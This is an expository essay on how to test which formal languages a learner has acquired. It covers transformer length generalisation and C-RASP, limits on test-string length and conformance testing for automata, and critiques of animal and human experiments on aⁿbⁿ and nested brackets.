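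This doesn't work for (ab+aabb)\*. The first count is 1 after both a and aab, but the next symbol can be an a only in the first case. A second count would have to differ between the two cases. To stay within fixed limits however often the blocks repeat, it must return to its starting value after both ab and aabb. Both blocks begin with the same step, from 0 to 1 on the first count, and end with the same step back. The effects of the middle two symbols of aabb on the second count must therefore cancel out, so the second count is also the same after a and aab. The same argument applies to every later count. Yang and colleagues prove that counts without fixed limits don't help either.

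The method repeatedly searches for a new bounded count that separates more of the automaton's states, until it has separated all the states it needs to or no such count exists.

### How well C-RASP predicts

Yang and colleagues then tested 125 regular languages, including 100 that they generated systematically. They trained small transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. After each symbol, the network had to predict the state of the language's automaton. They removed positional information and put a separator between symbols so that the network couldn't work out the state directly from the latest symbol.

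Accuracy stayed nearly perfect far beyond the training lengths for languages in C-RASP, but collapsed soon after 50 symbols for languages outside it. The pattern was the same with ten times as much training data, and also on a further set of 50 languages that were more complex, with training strings of up to 200 symbols.

The failures are stronger evidence than the successes. For each language, Yang and colleagues chose the network settings that did best on the longest test strings, and their main results show the best of up to five successful training runs. Failures on languages outside C-RASP therefore occurred despite selection for the best performance. For languages inside it, the main results show only that some training run generalises, although averages over the successful runs give the same overall picture. The results are curves of accuracy against length, so there is no single score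 for how often the classification is right.

None of the older classifications separates the successes from the failures as well.

| Classification | Example that it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| R-trivial languages, whose smallest automata never return to a state they have left | (ab)ⁿ is outside, but transformers generalise on it |
| Star-free languages | "Last symbol other than e is b" is inside, but transformers fail |
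| AC⁰ | "Last symbol other than e is b" is inside, but transformers fail |
| TC⁰ | Parity is inside, but transformers fail |
| Regular languages | Parity is inside, but transformers fail, while they generalise on aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which is outside |

Li and Cotterell concluded that transformers consistently fail to generalise outside the R-trivial languages. Yang and colleagues point out that this earlier study tested only three languages that are in C-RASP but not R-trivial. It also trained networks to accept or reject whole strings, whereas Yang and colleagues gave them the automaton's state after every symbol. A tester normally has far less information about a subject, and the extra information could make the right algorithm easier to find. C-RASP may therefore predict generalisation less well when networks receive only a "yes" or "no" at the end of each string.

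A more basic problem is that transformers can fail to generalise on a language that is in C-RASP. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of parity with a limit on how many a's a string can contain. If the limit is 50, for instance, a program can list the permitted totals (0, 2, 4 and so on up to 50), so the language is in C-RASP, yet transformers fail to generalise on it. The sceptic's point about finite records applies here too, because a limit that no experiment reaches can move a language into a class.

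Zetzsche and colleagues suggest looking at the size of the program as well. A program for capped parity has to list every permitted total, so its length grows in proportion to the cap. A program that checks for more than k a's only has to contain the number k, which takes about ten binary digits when k is 1,000. For two restricted versions of C-RASP that cover both examples, they prove that the number of training strings a learner needs is at most exponential in the length of the program. This is an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that capped parity needs that many strings. But it is consistent with their experiments, in which transformers generalised almost perfectly on the counting task and failed on capped parity for moderate values of the cap.

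### Networks with a stack or a tape

Defenders of the Chomsky hierarchy can reply that it was always a classification of memory, and that it works for networks whose memory resembles that of its machines. Delétang and colleagues found that networks with a stack or a tape broadly matched the context-free and context-sensitive levels. Strobl and colleagues note that researchers had successfully related recurrent networks to finite automata, counter machines and Turing machines before turning to transformers. *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* suggests that recurrent networks do better than transformers on regular languages because their structure is more like that of automata. *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers have also added stacks to transformers in the hope of making nested patterns easier to learn.

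This is a good defence of the hierarchy for those networks, but the agreement partly follows from their design. If a network is given a stack and learns to use it, we would expect it to do well on tasks that need one. The result shows that training can make use of the extra memory, which isn't guaranteed, but it leaves open whether the hierarchy would correctly rank tasks for a network without such a memory.

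Recurrence isn't enough to make a network fit the hierarchy either. Mamba can't recognise parity at finite precision, and an LSTM's counters can handle aⁿbⁿcⁿ but not mirror strings, which are a level lower. Both results depend on how the network can update its memory, and the hierarchy's four levels don't distinguish between kinds of update.

A tester who knows the architecture can choose a suitable classification. If the design is unknown, reporting which languages the system handled is safer than assigning it a level. A system that handles aⁿbⁿcⁿ but fails on parity would look inconsistent on the Chomsky hierarchy, though we would expect that result from a transformer.

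## How long the test strings must be

Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify a machine of unknown size. But if a tester knows that the subject is a finite-state automaton with at most ten states, the answers for all strings up to a certain length are enough to determine which language it accepts, and testing can stop there. The tester and the sceptic therefore disagree partly about whether anyone can know a limit on the number of states.

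### The limit for finite-state automata

If two automata with m and n states accept different languages, some string of at most m + n − 2 letters separates them, meaning that one accepts it and the other rejects it. To prove this, we pool all m + n states and sort them into groups. At stage k, two states are in the same group if starting from either one gives the same answer on every string of up to k letters.

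At stage 0 the only string is the empty one, so there are two groups, the accepting and the rejecting states. (If there were only one group, the automata would accept the same language.) At each later stage, two states stay together only if they gave the same answer at stage 0 and every letter takes them to states that were together at the previous stage. So if one stage splits no group, no later stage will either. Until then, each stage adds at least one group. There are two groups at the start and never more than m + n, so the splitting ends by stage m + n − 2. If the two starting states are still together then, no string separates them.

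For two automata with ten states each, the limit is 18 letters. A two-letter alphabet gives 524,287 strings up to that length, few enough for a computer program to test. The limit can't be lower. One ten-state automaton can reject only the strings whose length ends in the digit 9, while another rejects only those whose length is a positive multiple of 9. They accept the same strings up to 17 letters long and first differ at 18.

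*Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* proved the weaker result that some separating string is shorter than m times n. For two ten-state automata, that string could have up to 99 letters, and there are about 10³⁰ strings of that length or shorter. Rabin and Scott also showed that an automaton with r states accepts infinitely many strings if and only if it accepts one with at least r letters but fewer than 2r. A tester who knows that the subject has at most ten states can therefore find out whether it accepts infinitely many strings by presenting every string of 10 to 19 letters.

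*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) shows how a tester with no particular automaton in mind can reconstruct one with n states, where n is at least two, from its answers to all strings of up to 2n − 2 letters. Each state can be reached in at most n − 1 letters, and at most n − 2 letters are enough to distinguish any two states of the smallest automaton for the language. The tester takes each opening of up to n letters and records which continuations of up to n − 2 letters the subject accepts after it. Openings with the same record lead to the same state, and adding a letter to an opening shows which state that letter leads to.

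### Conformance testing

Presenting every string soon becomes impractical. For two automata with 30 states each, the limit is 58 letters, which allows about 576 quadrillion strings. Engineers face the same problem when they check whether a device they can't open behaves like its specification. In the 1970s, M. P. Vasilevskii and T. S. Chow independently found a method, now called the W-method, that needs far fewer tests. It assumes that the specification has no redundant states and that the device has at most e more states than the specification.

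Each test string has three parts:

- an opening that leads to one of the specification's states
- any string of up to e + 1 letters
- an ending from a fixed set that separates every pair of the specification's states

If the device passes, the openings must lead to as many different states in the device as the specification has, because the endings distinguish those states. Extending the openings one letter at a time reaches at least one new state at each step until none are left, so e letters are enough to reach every state. The one remaining letter tests every transition, and the endings check that each transition leads to a state that behaves correctly.

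A ten-state specification with a two-letter alphabet has ten openings and at most nine endings. The table compares the W-method with presenting every string up to the general limit.

| Extra states allowed | General limit in letters | Strings up to that limit | Most tests the W-method needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 524,287 | 270 |
| 5 | 23 | 16,777,215 | 11,430 |
| 10 | 28 | 536,870,911 | 368,550 |
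| 20 | 38 | 549,755,813,887 | 377,487,270 |

The reduction is large, but the number of tests still roughly doubles with each extra state. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives the general rate of growth as n² multiplied by the alphabet size raised to the power e + 1.

Moore's combination-lock example shows that no choice of tests can avoid this exponential growth. An automaton that accepts a single 20-letter code over a two-letter alphabet and rejects everything else has 22 states. Until someone enters the code, it behaves exactly like a one-state automaton that rejects everything, and there are 1,048,576 codes to try.

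Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, argue that a tester usually cannot sensibly assume that a device has only a few extra states, since every additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states. They propose assuming instead that every state of the device is at most k letters away from a state that one of the openings reaches. With ten openings, two letters and k = 10, this allows up to 20,470 states. They prove that the W-method's existing tests cover every device that fits this assumption. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) gives a similar result for a wider family of automata, including those that only accept or reject.

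This is a much better assumption for engineers, because the faults they look for tend to be close to normal behaviour. It is less useful for answering the sceptic, because an automaton that follows the specification until a counter reaches 1,000 has states about 1,000 letters from any opening. With k = 10, the tester would be assuming that no such automaton is present.

### Learning by asking questions

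Conformance testing starts from a specification, which someone studying an animal or a trained network may not have. In 1987 Dana Angluin described an algorithm that builds one by asking two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether the subject accepts a given string. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is right, and if it isn't, the answer includes a string that the automaton classifies wrongly.

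The algorithm keeps a table of which endings the subject accepts after which openings. Once the table is complete enough to define an automaton, the algorithm proposes that automaton. Each counterexample adds at least one state to the next proposal, so if the smallest correct automaton has n states, the algorithm makes at most n − 1 wrong proposals. The number of membership queries grows polynomially with n and the length of the longest counterexample.

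Angluin's algorithm is fast because it leaves the hardest part, finding counterexamples to a proposed automaton, to equivalence queries. A songbird or a network can't answer those queries. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) describes using conformance tests to look for counterexamples instead, but the number of tests is again exponential in the number of extra states allowed. If the subject is a combination lock and the tests don't include its code, the algorithm will settle on the one-state automaton that rejects everything.

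Both approaches also assume that the subject starts each string in the same state, which is realistic for a trained network but not for an animal.

### Length complexity

Chen and colleagues extend the question from automata to any way of describing languages, such as grammars or programs, that has a measure of description size. They define the length complexity at size c as the smallest N such that any two distinct languages with descriptions of size at most c differ on some string of at most N letters. For finite-state automata with size measured in states, the length complexity is at most 2c − 2.

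If the tester has the answers for every string up to length N, the smallest description that fits them must describe the right language. With only shorter strings, two candidates may still fit all the answers, and Chen and colleagues prove that no other way of choosing a description can guarantee success.

This guarantee needs a limit on size. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that one stopping point can work for every candidate only if there are finitely many candidates. In the paper's example, the subject either rejects every string or accepts exactly one. However many strings it has rejected, the one it accepts might still be to come. The paper also shows that a limit for testing in order of length doesn't carry over to other orders, some of which can delay the decisive strings for as long as we like. A tester who skips some of the shorter strings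 therefore needs a separate argument, such as the one behind the W-method.

The length complexity is always finite if there are finitely many descriptions of each size, because any two different languages disagree on some string. But it may be impossible to work out how large it is. Chen and colleagues prove that an algorithm can compute an upper limit on it for every c exactly when an algorithm can decide whether any two descriptions define the same language. Their result assumes that an algorithm can also decide whether a described language contains a given string.

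If we can compute a limit on test-string length, we can decide whether two descriptions are equivalent by checking every string up to the limit for the larger description. If they agree on all of these strings, they define the same language. Conversely, suppose we can decide whether two descriptions are equivalent. To find the limit for size c, we list every pair of descriptions of size at most c and discard the equivalent pairs. For each remaining pair, we try strings in order of length until the two descriptions disagree, which must happen eventually. The limit is the length of the longest string this search needs.

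### Stacks and grammars

The theorem gives different results for two kinds of description that both use a stack. In 1997 Géraud Sénizergues proved that an algorithm can decide whether two deterministic pushdown automata accept the same language. A computable limit on the length of the test strings therefore exists for these automata, but the explicit limits that followed from later proofs are too large for anyone to present strings that long. They are towers of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height grows with the size of the automata.

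No algorithm can decide whether any two context-free grammars generate the same language, so there is no computable limit on how long the test strings must be. This is true even of linear grammars, in which each rule produces at most one placeholder, as in the two-rule grammar for aⁿbⁿ. For grammars of any particular size, some finite length is enough, but no program can take the size as input and always return a sufficient length.

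The required length can grow very quickly with the size of the grammar. For any Turing machine that halts, there is a grammar that generates every string except the complete record of the machine's run. A tester can distinguish this grammar from one that generates every string only by presenting that record. One Turing machine with five states and two tape symbols runs for 47,176,870 steps before it halts. A machine with six states runs for more steps than an exponential tower of fifteen 10s, although its grammar is only slightly larger.

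### Programs that count

Chen and colleagues also found limits for some C-RASP programs, the counting programs that help predict which languages transformers learn. The simplest kind compares the number of 1s in a string with a fixed proportion of its length, plus or minus a constant. For programs of this kind with no number larger than T, the limit grows at most in proportion to T². They found another limit for a restricted kind of program with two layers of counting, but left the general case open.

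In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang and colleagues proved that no computable limit exists once programs can nest counts two deep, for example by counting the positions at which two other counts are equal. Their proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method of deciding whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such method exists.

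Any equation of this kind can be broken down into simple ones of the form x = c, x + y = z or x × y = z. Yang and colleagues give each variable its own letter and let the number of times the letter occurs stand for the variable's value. A program can easily check that the number of x's plus the number of y's equals the number of z's. Multiplication is harder because C-RASP can add and compare counts but can't multiply them. For 3 × 2 = 6, they would use the following string, where the capitals are extra marker letters:

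xxx zzz y ZZZ Y zzz y ZZZ Y

There are three x's, two y's and six z's. The program compares running totals to check that the blocks have the right length. At each y, the number of z's minus the number of Z's must equal the number of x's. At each Y, the numbers of z's and Z's must be equal. Further checks make sure the letters occur in the right order.

A string encodes a system of equations in separated parts, one for each equation, and the program checks that each variable has the same value in every part. The program accepts some string if and only if the original equation has a solution. An algorithm that could decide whether two C-RASP programs are equivalent could therefore solve Hilbert's tenth problem by comparing this program with one that rejects everything. Since that is impossible, the theorem of Chen and colleagues rules out a computable limit.

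A small equation can require enormous strings. In the smallest solution of x² = 991y² + 1 with y greater than zero, x has 30 digits. A program for this equation would accept only strings with more than 10⁵⁹ letters, because each string has to contain x² copies of some letter. In any experiment we could run, the program would behave exactly like one that rejects everything.

This doesn't contradict the limit that Chen and colleagues found for two layers. Their restricted programs can't include conditions such as "the number of a's minus the number of b's is at most 4". Yang and colleagues prove that these programs can't even recognise balanced brackets with a fixed maximum depth.

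### Transformers that round every number

Yang and colleagues found a computable limit for a smaller part of C-RASP, whose programs can add counts together and compare the total with a fixed number, but can't subtract one count from another. These programs can check whether a string has at least 1,000 a's, but not whether it has more a's than b's. They recognise the same languages as transformers that round every number, including the attention weights, to a fixed number of bits. There is again no computable limit for transformers that round every number except the attention weights. Whether a tester can calculate the string length at which to stop may therefore depend on which numbers the network rounds.

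The limit for the smaller part of C-RASP is exponential in the size of the program. To prove this, Yang and colleagues combine two programs into one that accepts exactly the strings on which the two disagree. They then translate the combined program into a logic that can't count directly and can refer only to what occurred earlier in the string. "At least 1,000 a's" becomes "an a, with an a before it, with an a before that", and so on for 1,000 a's, so the translation can be exponentially longer than the program. Any formula in this logic that accepts at least one string accepts one whose length is at most a fixed power of the formula's length.

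They also show that the exponential growth is unavoidable. A program that checks for at least 2ᵖ a's needs only about p binary digits to write the number. To separate it from a program that rejects everything, a tester needs a string of at least 2ᵖ letters, which is over a million for p = 20 and over a billion for p = 30. A one-layer transformer with precision proportional to p can recognise this language. The general limit for transformers also grows exponentially with some power of the number of layers and the number of values at each position, so it is far too high to use for a large network.

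Trying every string up to an exponential length would take a doubly exponential number of tests. Zetzsche and colleagues reduced this to an exponential number by showing that a tester needs only strings with a short compressed form, such as "a repeated 1,000,000 times, then b". This holds for the smaller part of C-RASP and for programs that don't nest counts. The result supports the common practice of testing with long, repetitive strings, although the strings may still have to be exponentially long.

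### Identifying a language and identifying its class

All these limits depend on what kind of description the tester assumes. If the tester assumes a finite-state automaton with at most ten states, the answers for every string of up to 18 letters determine which regular language the subject accepts. They don't show that the language is regular, because the tester assumed that from the start. The computable limit for transformers has the same drawback, since the rounded transformers recognise only regular languages.

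Even with no limit on the subject's size, tests can establish a minimum number of states. Suppose a subject accepts aⁿbⁿ for every n from 1 to 1,001 and rejects aⁱbʲ whenever 1 ≤ j < i ≤ 1,001. As in the proof that no finite-state automaton recognises aⁿbⁿ, no two of these runs of a's can lead to the same state. A finite-state automaton would therefore need at least 1,001 states to give these 501,501 answers.

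If the tester is sure that the subject is either a finite-state automaton with at most 1,000 states or a counter machine, these answers prove that it is a counter machine. The proof depends on ruling out larger automata in advance, because an automaton with 2,004 states could handle every n up to 1,001 and would give the same answers.

A tester could in principle determine the class without choosing between such different machines in advance. If a deterministic pushdown automaton of at most a known size recognizes the subject's language, the tester can compute how long the test strings must be, identify the language, and then use Stearns's method to decide whether it is regular. If the tester instead knows the size of a context-free grammar for the language, they can't in general compute a sufficient length, and no algorithm can decide for every context-free grammar whether its language is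 regular.

A subject's answers can only establish a minimum number of states, so a tester needs other evidence to set an upper limit. A network's design provides one, but comparing two networks that each have an 8,192-bit hidden state could take strings of nearly 2⁸¹⁹³ letters. To justify a limit as low as 1,000 states, the tester would need evidence about how the network uses its hidden state or, for an animal, how its memory works.

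## What tests on animals and people have shown

Since 2004, researchers have tested monkeys, songbirds, children and adults on aⁿbⁿ and related patterns, and several have concluded that a species can or can't go beyond finite-state power. None of the best-known experiments used the test strings needed to support such a conclusion. A simple finite-state rule could explain the subjects' successes and would also have been enough to pass the tests they failed.

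### Tamarins and students

In *Computational Constraints on Syntactic Processing in a Nonhuman Primate*, Fitch and Hauser (2004) played strings of syllables to cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey. The a's were drawn from eight meaningless syllables in a woman's voice, and the b's from eight in a man's voice. Ten monkeys heard 60 strings of the form (ab)ⁿ and another ten heard 60 of the form aⁿbⁿ, with n always two or three. The strings played in their home cages for 20 minutes one evening. The next morning each monkey heard eight new strings, four from each pattern, and the researchers noted whether it looked towards the loudspeaker, which they took as a sign of surprise.

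Monkeys that had heard (ab)ⁿ strings looked in response to 72 per cent of the strings that broke the pattern and 34 per cent of those that fit it. Monkeys that had heard aⁿbⁿ strings looked in response to 29 per cent of the strings that broke the pattern and 31 per cent of those that fit it, so they gave no sign of noticing the difference. University students heard the same strings for less than three minutes and then judged whether new ones followed the same pattern. They scored 93 per cent on (ab)ⁿ and 85 per cent on aⁿbⁿ.

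Fitch and Hauser accept that success on aⁿbⁿ can't prove that a subject has more than finite-state power. They argue that failure is more informative if the same species succeeds on a matched task. They conclude that tamarins can't spontaneously master a pattern above the finite-state level.

However, a finite-state automaton could have passed both tests. Every test string came from one of the two patterns, and Rogers and Pullum held that this pair gives no evidence about the finite-state boundary. A monkey that had heard aⁿbⁿ could tell the patterns apart just by listening for a b directly before an a, which occurs in every (ab)ⁿ test string and in no string of aⁿbⁿ. The students could have scored 85 per cent without comparing the number of a's with the number of b's. The tamarins' failure can't be due to the lack of a stack or counter, because the task didn't require one.

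Fitch and Hauser ruled out some other causes of the monkeys' failure. The monkeys could tell the two voices apart, since the (ab)ⁿ group succeeded. Long runs of one voice weren't the problem, because the results were the same for four-syllable strings alone. Two earlier attempts to teach tamarins aⁿbⁿ, one of them with musical tones, had also failed. But *Lessons learned in animal acoustic cognition through comparisons with humans* points out that tamarins have a small vocal repertoire and little ability to learn new calls, and that they might have learned the pattern with training.

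### Why aⁿbⁿ is not a test of recursion

Fitch and Hauser's paper doesn't mention recursion, but in a commentary in the same issue, David Premack reported that tamarins are incapable of it. Fitch and Friederici describe how the mistake spread. A study of starlings two years later had "recursive" in its title, and a commentary on that study described aⁿbⁿ as generally assumed to be recursive.

Recursive rules, which can apply to their own output, can generate both aⁿbⁿ and (ab)ⁿ. The rule S → aSb generates the first pattern and S → abS generates the second, each together with S → ab. Recursion therefore doesn't distinguish the two patterns, and a counter can recognise aⁿbⁿ without recursion, as Rogers and Hauser noted.

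The comparison with nested clauses is also misleading because each verb in "the bird the cat chased escaped" belongs to a particular noun, whereas no a in aⁿbⁿ belongs with a particular b. Some researchers have therefore paired each a with its own b during exposure, then tested people on strings with equal numbers of a's and b's but the wrong pairs. Fitch and Friederici report that people in two early studies failed to notice the wrong pairs. In one, by de Vries and colleagues, Dutch speakers rejected strings with unequal numbers of a's and b's, which suggests that they had learned something about number but nothing about nesting. With suitable training, people in later studies learned either nested or crossed pairs.

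*Recursive sequence generation in crows* (Liao, Brecht and colleagues, 2022) mentions another clue from a human study that used the tamarins' syllables. People did better on longer strings, whereas nested clauses get harder as the number of unfinished clauses grows. This makes sense if people were listening for switches between the voices, because ababab has five switches and abab has only three.

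There is little doubt that people can recognise aⁿbⁿ, since anyone who knows the rule can, with enough patience, check a string of 1,346 a's followed by 1,346 b's. The experiments instead test what people learn without being told the rule.

### Starlings and unequal numbers

In *Recursive syntactic pattern learning by songbirds*, Gentner, Fenn and colleagues (2006) tested European starlings, which learn complex songs, using strings built from pieces of those songs. Eight "rattles" served as a's and eight "warbles" as b's. The researchers trained 11 birds to respond to one pattern and hold back for the other, using eight strings of the form aabb and eight of the form abab. Nine birds learned the task, after about 30,000 trials on average. The first four to reach stable performance went on to further tests.

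The researchers measured performance with d′, which is zero for guessing and rises as a subject tells two kinds of string apart more reliably. The four birds averaged 2.52 on the training strings.

| Test strings | Explanation under test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New aabb and abab | The birds memorised 16 strings | d′ of 1.08 in the first 100 trials |
| aaabbb and ababab | They learned only four-sound strings | d′ of 1.37 |
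| aaaabbbb and abababab | They learned only four-sound strings | d′ of 1.27 |
| aaaa, bbbb, abba, baab | They listened for one pair of neighbouring sounds | They separated these less well than aabb and abab |
| abbb, aaab, aabbb, aaabb | They checked only that a's come before b's | They responded differently from how they did to aabb and aaaabbbb |

The foils in the fourth row test whether the birds used a simpler strategy. A bird that attended only to the first two sounds, for example, would separate aaaa from abba as well as it separates aabb from abab. The starlings didn't, so Gentner and colleagues rejected this explanation, and similar ones on the same grounds. They concluded that the birds had learned aⁿbⁿ or something equivalent, but accepted that a "heavily contrived" finite-state grammar might also account for the results.

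This experiment was much better than the one with tamarins because it included unequal numbers. But most of the published results combine data from the four birds.

### Different rules in different birds

van Heijningen, de Visser and colleagues (2009), in *Simple rules can explain discrimination of putative recursive syntactic structures*, ran a similar experiment with eight zebra finches and analysed each bird separately. All eight learned to distinguish aabb from abab and could do so with new examples of the same types of sound. The researchers then replaced both types of sound with two others, keeping the order the same. Seven of the eight birds had to learn the task again from the beginning. They had probably learned how the strings sounded overall, without learning a pattern that could apply to any sounds. Nobody had tried this with the starlings.

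Four of the finches, including the one that coped with the new sounds, then heard foils. The table gives each bird's average number of responses to 30 presentations of each string.

| Bird | Rewarded for | aabb | abab | aaaa | bbbb | baab | abba | Simple rule that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 570 | aabb | 28 | 1.5 | 22.5 | 0 | 8.5 | 1.5 | Respond if it starts with aa |
| 574 | aabb | 24.5 | 1 | 8 | 23 | 9.5 | 1.5 | Respond if it ends with bb |
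| 583 | abab | 0 | 22 | 0 | 25 | 2.5 | 26 | Respond unless it contains aa |
| 602 | abab | 3 | 25 | 2 | 22 | 1 | 26.5 | Respond unless it contains aa |

Bird 574 was the only bird that coped with new types of sound, so it had learned something abstract, but its rule still involved just the end of the string.

Averaging across birds would have hidden these individual differences. Of birds 570 and 574, one accepted aaaa nearly as often as aabb, and the other accepted bbbb nearly as often as aabb. On average, the two responded about 26 times to aabb, 15 to aaaa and 12 to bbbb, which would suggest that both preferred the correct pattern and were somewhat unsure about the foils.

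van Heijningen and colleagues argue that the same thing could have happened with the starlings. They add that the starlings' d′ for aaaa and abba was 0.99, which is lower than for the correct patterns but still well above zero, so some of the birds may have been relying on the first two sounds.

Zuidema (2013) tested this idea by simulation in *Context-freeness Revisited*. In one simulated population, 70 per cent of the birds used the aⁿbⁿ rule, and the others either rejected long strings or guessed. In another, the birds used a mixture of finite-state rules in proportions roughly based on the zebra finches. Both populations produced the same pattern of d′ scores as the starlings, with lower scores for longer strings and much lower ones for the foils. The scores are therefore not enough to tell whether any starling had learned aⁿbⁿ.

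Zuidema's comparison used the d′ scores, however, and the simulation's finite-state rules have more trouble explaining the starlings' responses to strings with unequal numbers of a and b sounds. All of these rules treat aaabb and aaabbb alike, because the two strings have the same first two sounds, the same last two and the same pairs of neighbours, and both fall on the same side of each length limit. The starlings responded differently to the two strings, which no mixture of these rules would produce.

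A slightly longer finite-state rule would account for the birds' responses. Suppose a bird accepts any string that starts with aa, ends with bb and has an even number of sounds. It would accept aabb, aaabbb and aaaabbbb. It would reject abbb for its beginning, aaab for its end, and aabbb and aaabb for their odd length, as well as all the other foils in the experiment. To detect this rule, the researchers needed Rogers and Pullum's foil aabbbb.

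I don't know of any reason to think starlings track even length, and nothing in their training rewarded it.

But a bird using the aⁿbⁿ rule should reject all four kinds of unequal string alike, and the starlings responded differently to each kind. Gentner and colleagues also list only three of the four as different from aaabbb, omitting aabbb. A bird that compared numbers approximately might behave like this, since two and three are harder to tell apart than one and three.

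### Bengalese finches and familiar sounds

In 2011, Abe and Watanabe reported that Bengalese finches could learn nested pairs by listening alone. Each A syllable was paired with its own F syllable, and a C syllable marked the middle, as in A₁CF₁ and A₁A₂CF₂F₁. The birds heard 16 strings of three syllables and 36 of five syllables over 60 minutes. The researchers then played new strings and compared how often each bird called during the five-minute test and in the five minutes before it. Calling dropped when the strings broke the pattern, but not when they followed it.

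Beckers, Bolhuis and colleagues (2012), in *Birdsong neurolinguistics*, obtained the strings and found a simpler explanation, that the birds could have recognised familiar strings. If a bird ignores which C it hears, the 36 longer strings reduce to 12. Every correct test string matched or contained one of these 12, and no incorrect test string did. This was true even of the longer correct strings, because adding a new pair around A₁A₂CF₂F₁ leaves the familiar string intact in the middle.

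A bird could also have memorised the strings without treating C specially, and accepted any test string that differed from a memorised one by a single syllable. Each correct test string would then match exactly three familiar strings, while most incorrect ones would match none. Either way, the birds needed only to remember sounds, and a finite-state automaton can easily store 12 or 36 short strings.

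Beckers and colleagues' explanation relies on abilities that birds are known to have, and the experiment can't rule it out, but they don't show that it is what the finches did. They recommend making correct and incorrect test strings sound equally familiar. Fitch and Friederici add that Abe and Watanabe apparently didn't test strings with unequal numbers of the syllable types, so the birds might have been checking only the order of the types.

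### Putting brackets in order

In *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians* (2020), Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues asked subjects to produce sequences of brackets, which they used because each opening bracket has an obvious partner. According to Vet Candy's *People and monkeys show similar thinking patterns*, the subjects were 10 US adults, 50 young children, 37 adults from the Tsimane' people of Bolivia and three macaques.

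Researchers trained subjects to touch four brackets, placed at random on a touchscreen, in the order { ( ) } or { [ ] }. They then presented the two inner pairs, ( ) and [ ], together for the first time and rewarded any order. Two of the 24 possible orders are nested, ( [ ] ) and [ ( ) ], so a subject touching brackets at random would produce a nested order about 8 per cent of the time. US adults did so on 93 per cent of trials, Tsimane' adults on 63 per cent, children on 43 per cent and monkeys on 26 per cent.

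A subject could score above 8 per cent just by remembering positions from training, where both of these opening brackets came second and both closing brackets came third. A subject who remembers only these positions will touch the opening brackets before the closing ones, but will cross the pairs, as in ( [ ) ], as often as nest them. Children nested the pairs 217 times and crossed them 84 times, so they were using more than the learned positions. The monkeys nested them 47 times and crossed them 50 times.

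After training on two more sequences, the monkeys nested a new combination 49 times and crossed it 19 times. Two of the three monkeys produced almost all the nested responses. The third mostly completed one pair, such as [ ], before starting the other. This order keeps together brackets that had been next to each other in training.

Ferrigno and colleagues recognised that the two successful monkeys might have combined the brackets' positions with learned associations between them. A monkey could touch ( and then [ because opening brackets come early, then ] because it had always followed [ in training, and finally the only bracket left. To exclude this strategy, the researchers used 30 combinations of brackets that the monkeys had never seen. They rewarded any order on the first five trials with each combination, and then only nested orders until the monkey got seven out of ten right.

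On those first five trials, the monkeys nested the pairs 135 times and crossed them 109 times. One monkey accounted for most of the difference, with 34 nested responses out of 50, while the other two nested the pairs close to half the time. Ferrigno and colleagues present the successful monkey as proof that a macaque can have this ability. Its behaviour suggests that it applied a rule to unfamiliar brackets, which learned associations between particular brackets can't explain.

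However, the rule need not be demanding. With two pairs, once a subject has touched both opening brackets, its only real choice is whether to match the latest bracket or the earlier one first. Matching the latest one first always gives a nested sequence and requires no memory of anything before that bracket. A third pair is needed to test whether the subject remembers the order of the earlier brackets.

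### Crows and a third pair

Liao and colleagues repeated the experiment with two carrion crows and then added a third pair of brackets. With two pairs, the crows nested the new combination on 80 of 212 trials and crossed it on 38. They nested at a rate similar to the children's and didn't need the extra training that the monkeys did.

For the harder test, the crows learned two sequences of three pairs, with different brackets in each. The researchers then mixed pairs from the two sequences in 18 ways. The crows produced a fully nested order on 579 of 1,343 trials (43 per cent). Touching six brackets at random would produce one less than 1 per cent of the time.

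Some of the combinations replaced one pair with the pair from the same position in the other sequence. The crows nested 65 per cent of these, but Liao and colleagues accept that learned positions could explain this. They put more weight on combinations in which two pairs had occupied the same position, such as two outer pairs and a middle one. Positions can't determine the order of those two pairs, and learned associations don't help in this example either, because no closing bracket had directly followed its partner in training. The crows nested 31 per cent of the combinations with conflicting positions, which Liao and colleagues call compelling evidence of recursion.

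The comparison with random touching makes this evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose a crow has learned only the position of each bracket, and guesses when two brackets had the same position. It will put the opening brackets before the closing ones, and will get the order of the two conflicting closing brackets right half the time. If it also makes occasional mistakes, it should nest combinations with such a conflict about half as often as those without one. The crows nested combinations without a conflict 65 per cent of the time, so they should have nested the others about 32.5 per cent of the time, which is close to the actual 31 per cent.

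Liao and colleagues report that a simple model based on positions failed to explain either crow's responses, but the rates of nesting alone don't support that conclusion. More than half of all responses were neither nested, nor fully crossed, nor one pair after another. The useful test would compare nested responses with those that differ from them only in the order of the two conflicting closing brackets.

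Liao and colleagues also chose not to test the crows on deeper sequences than they had trained on, because even children find it hard to extend nesting to a new depth and because longer sequences demand more working memory. Those are reasonable grounds for doubting that the crows would succeed, but without such a test, a finite-state automaton that handles three pairs explains the results as well as a stack does.

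### A redesigned test of aⁿbⁿ

Zuidema argues that the earlier experiments confused three questions: whether an animal can apply a rule such as aⁿbⁿ, whether it can learn the rule from examples, and whether it prefers that rule to simpler ones that also work. The starlings had tens of thousands of trials, but none of their training strings would have shown them that unequal numbers were wrong. A bird that listened for one pair of sounds could earn every reward. If it later failed with unequal numbers, that would show what it had chosen to learn rather than what it could learn.

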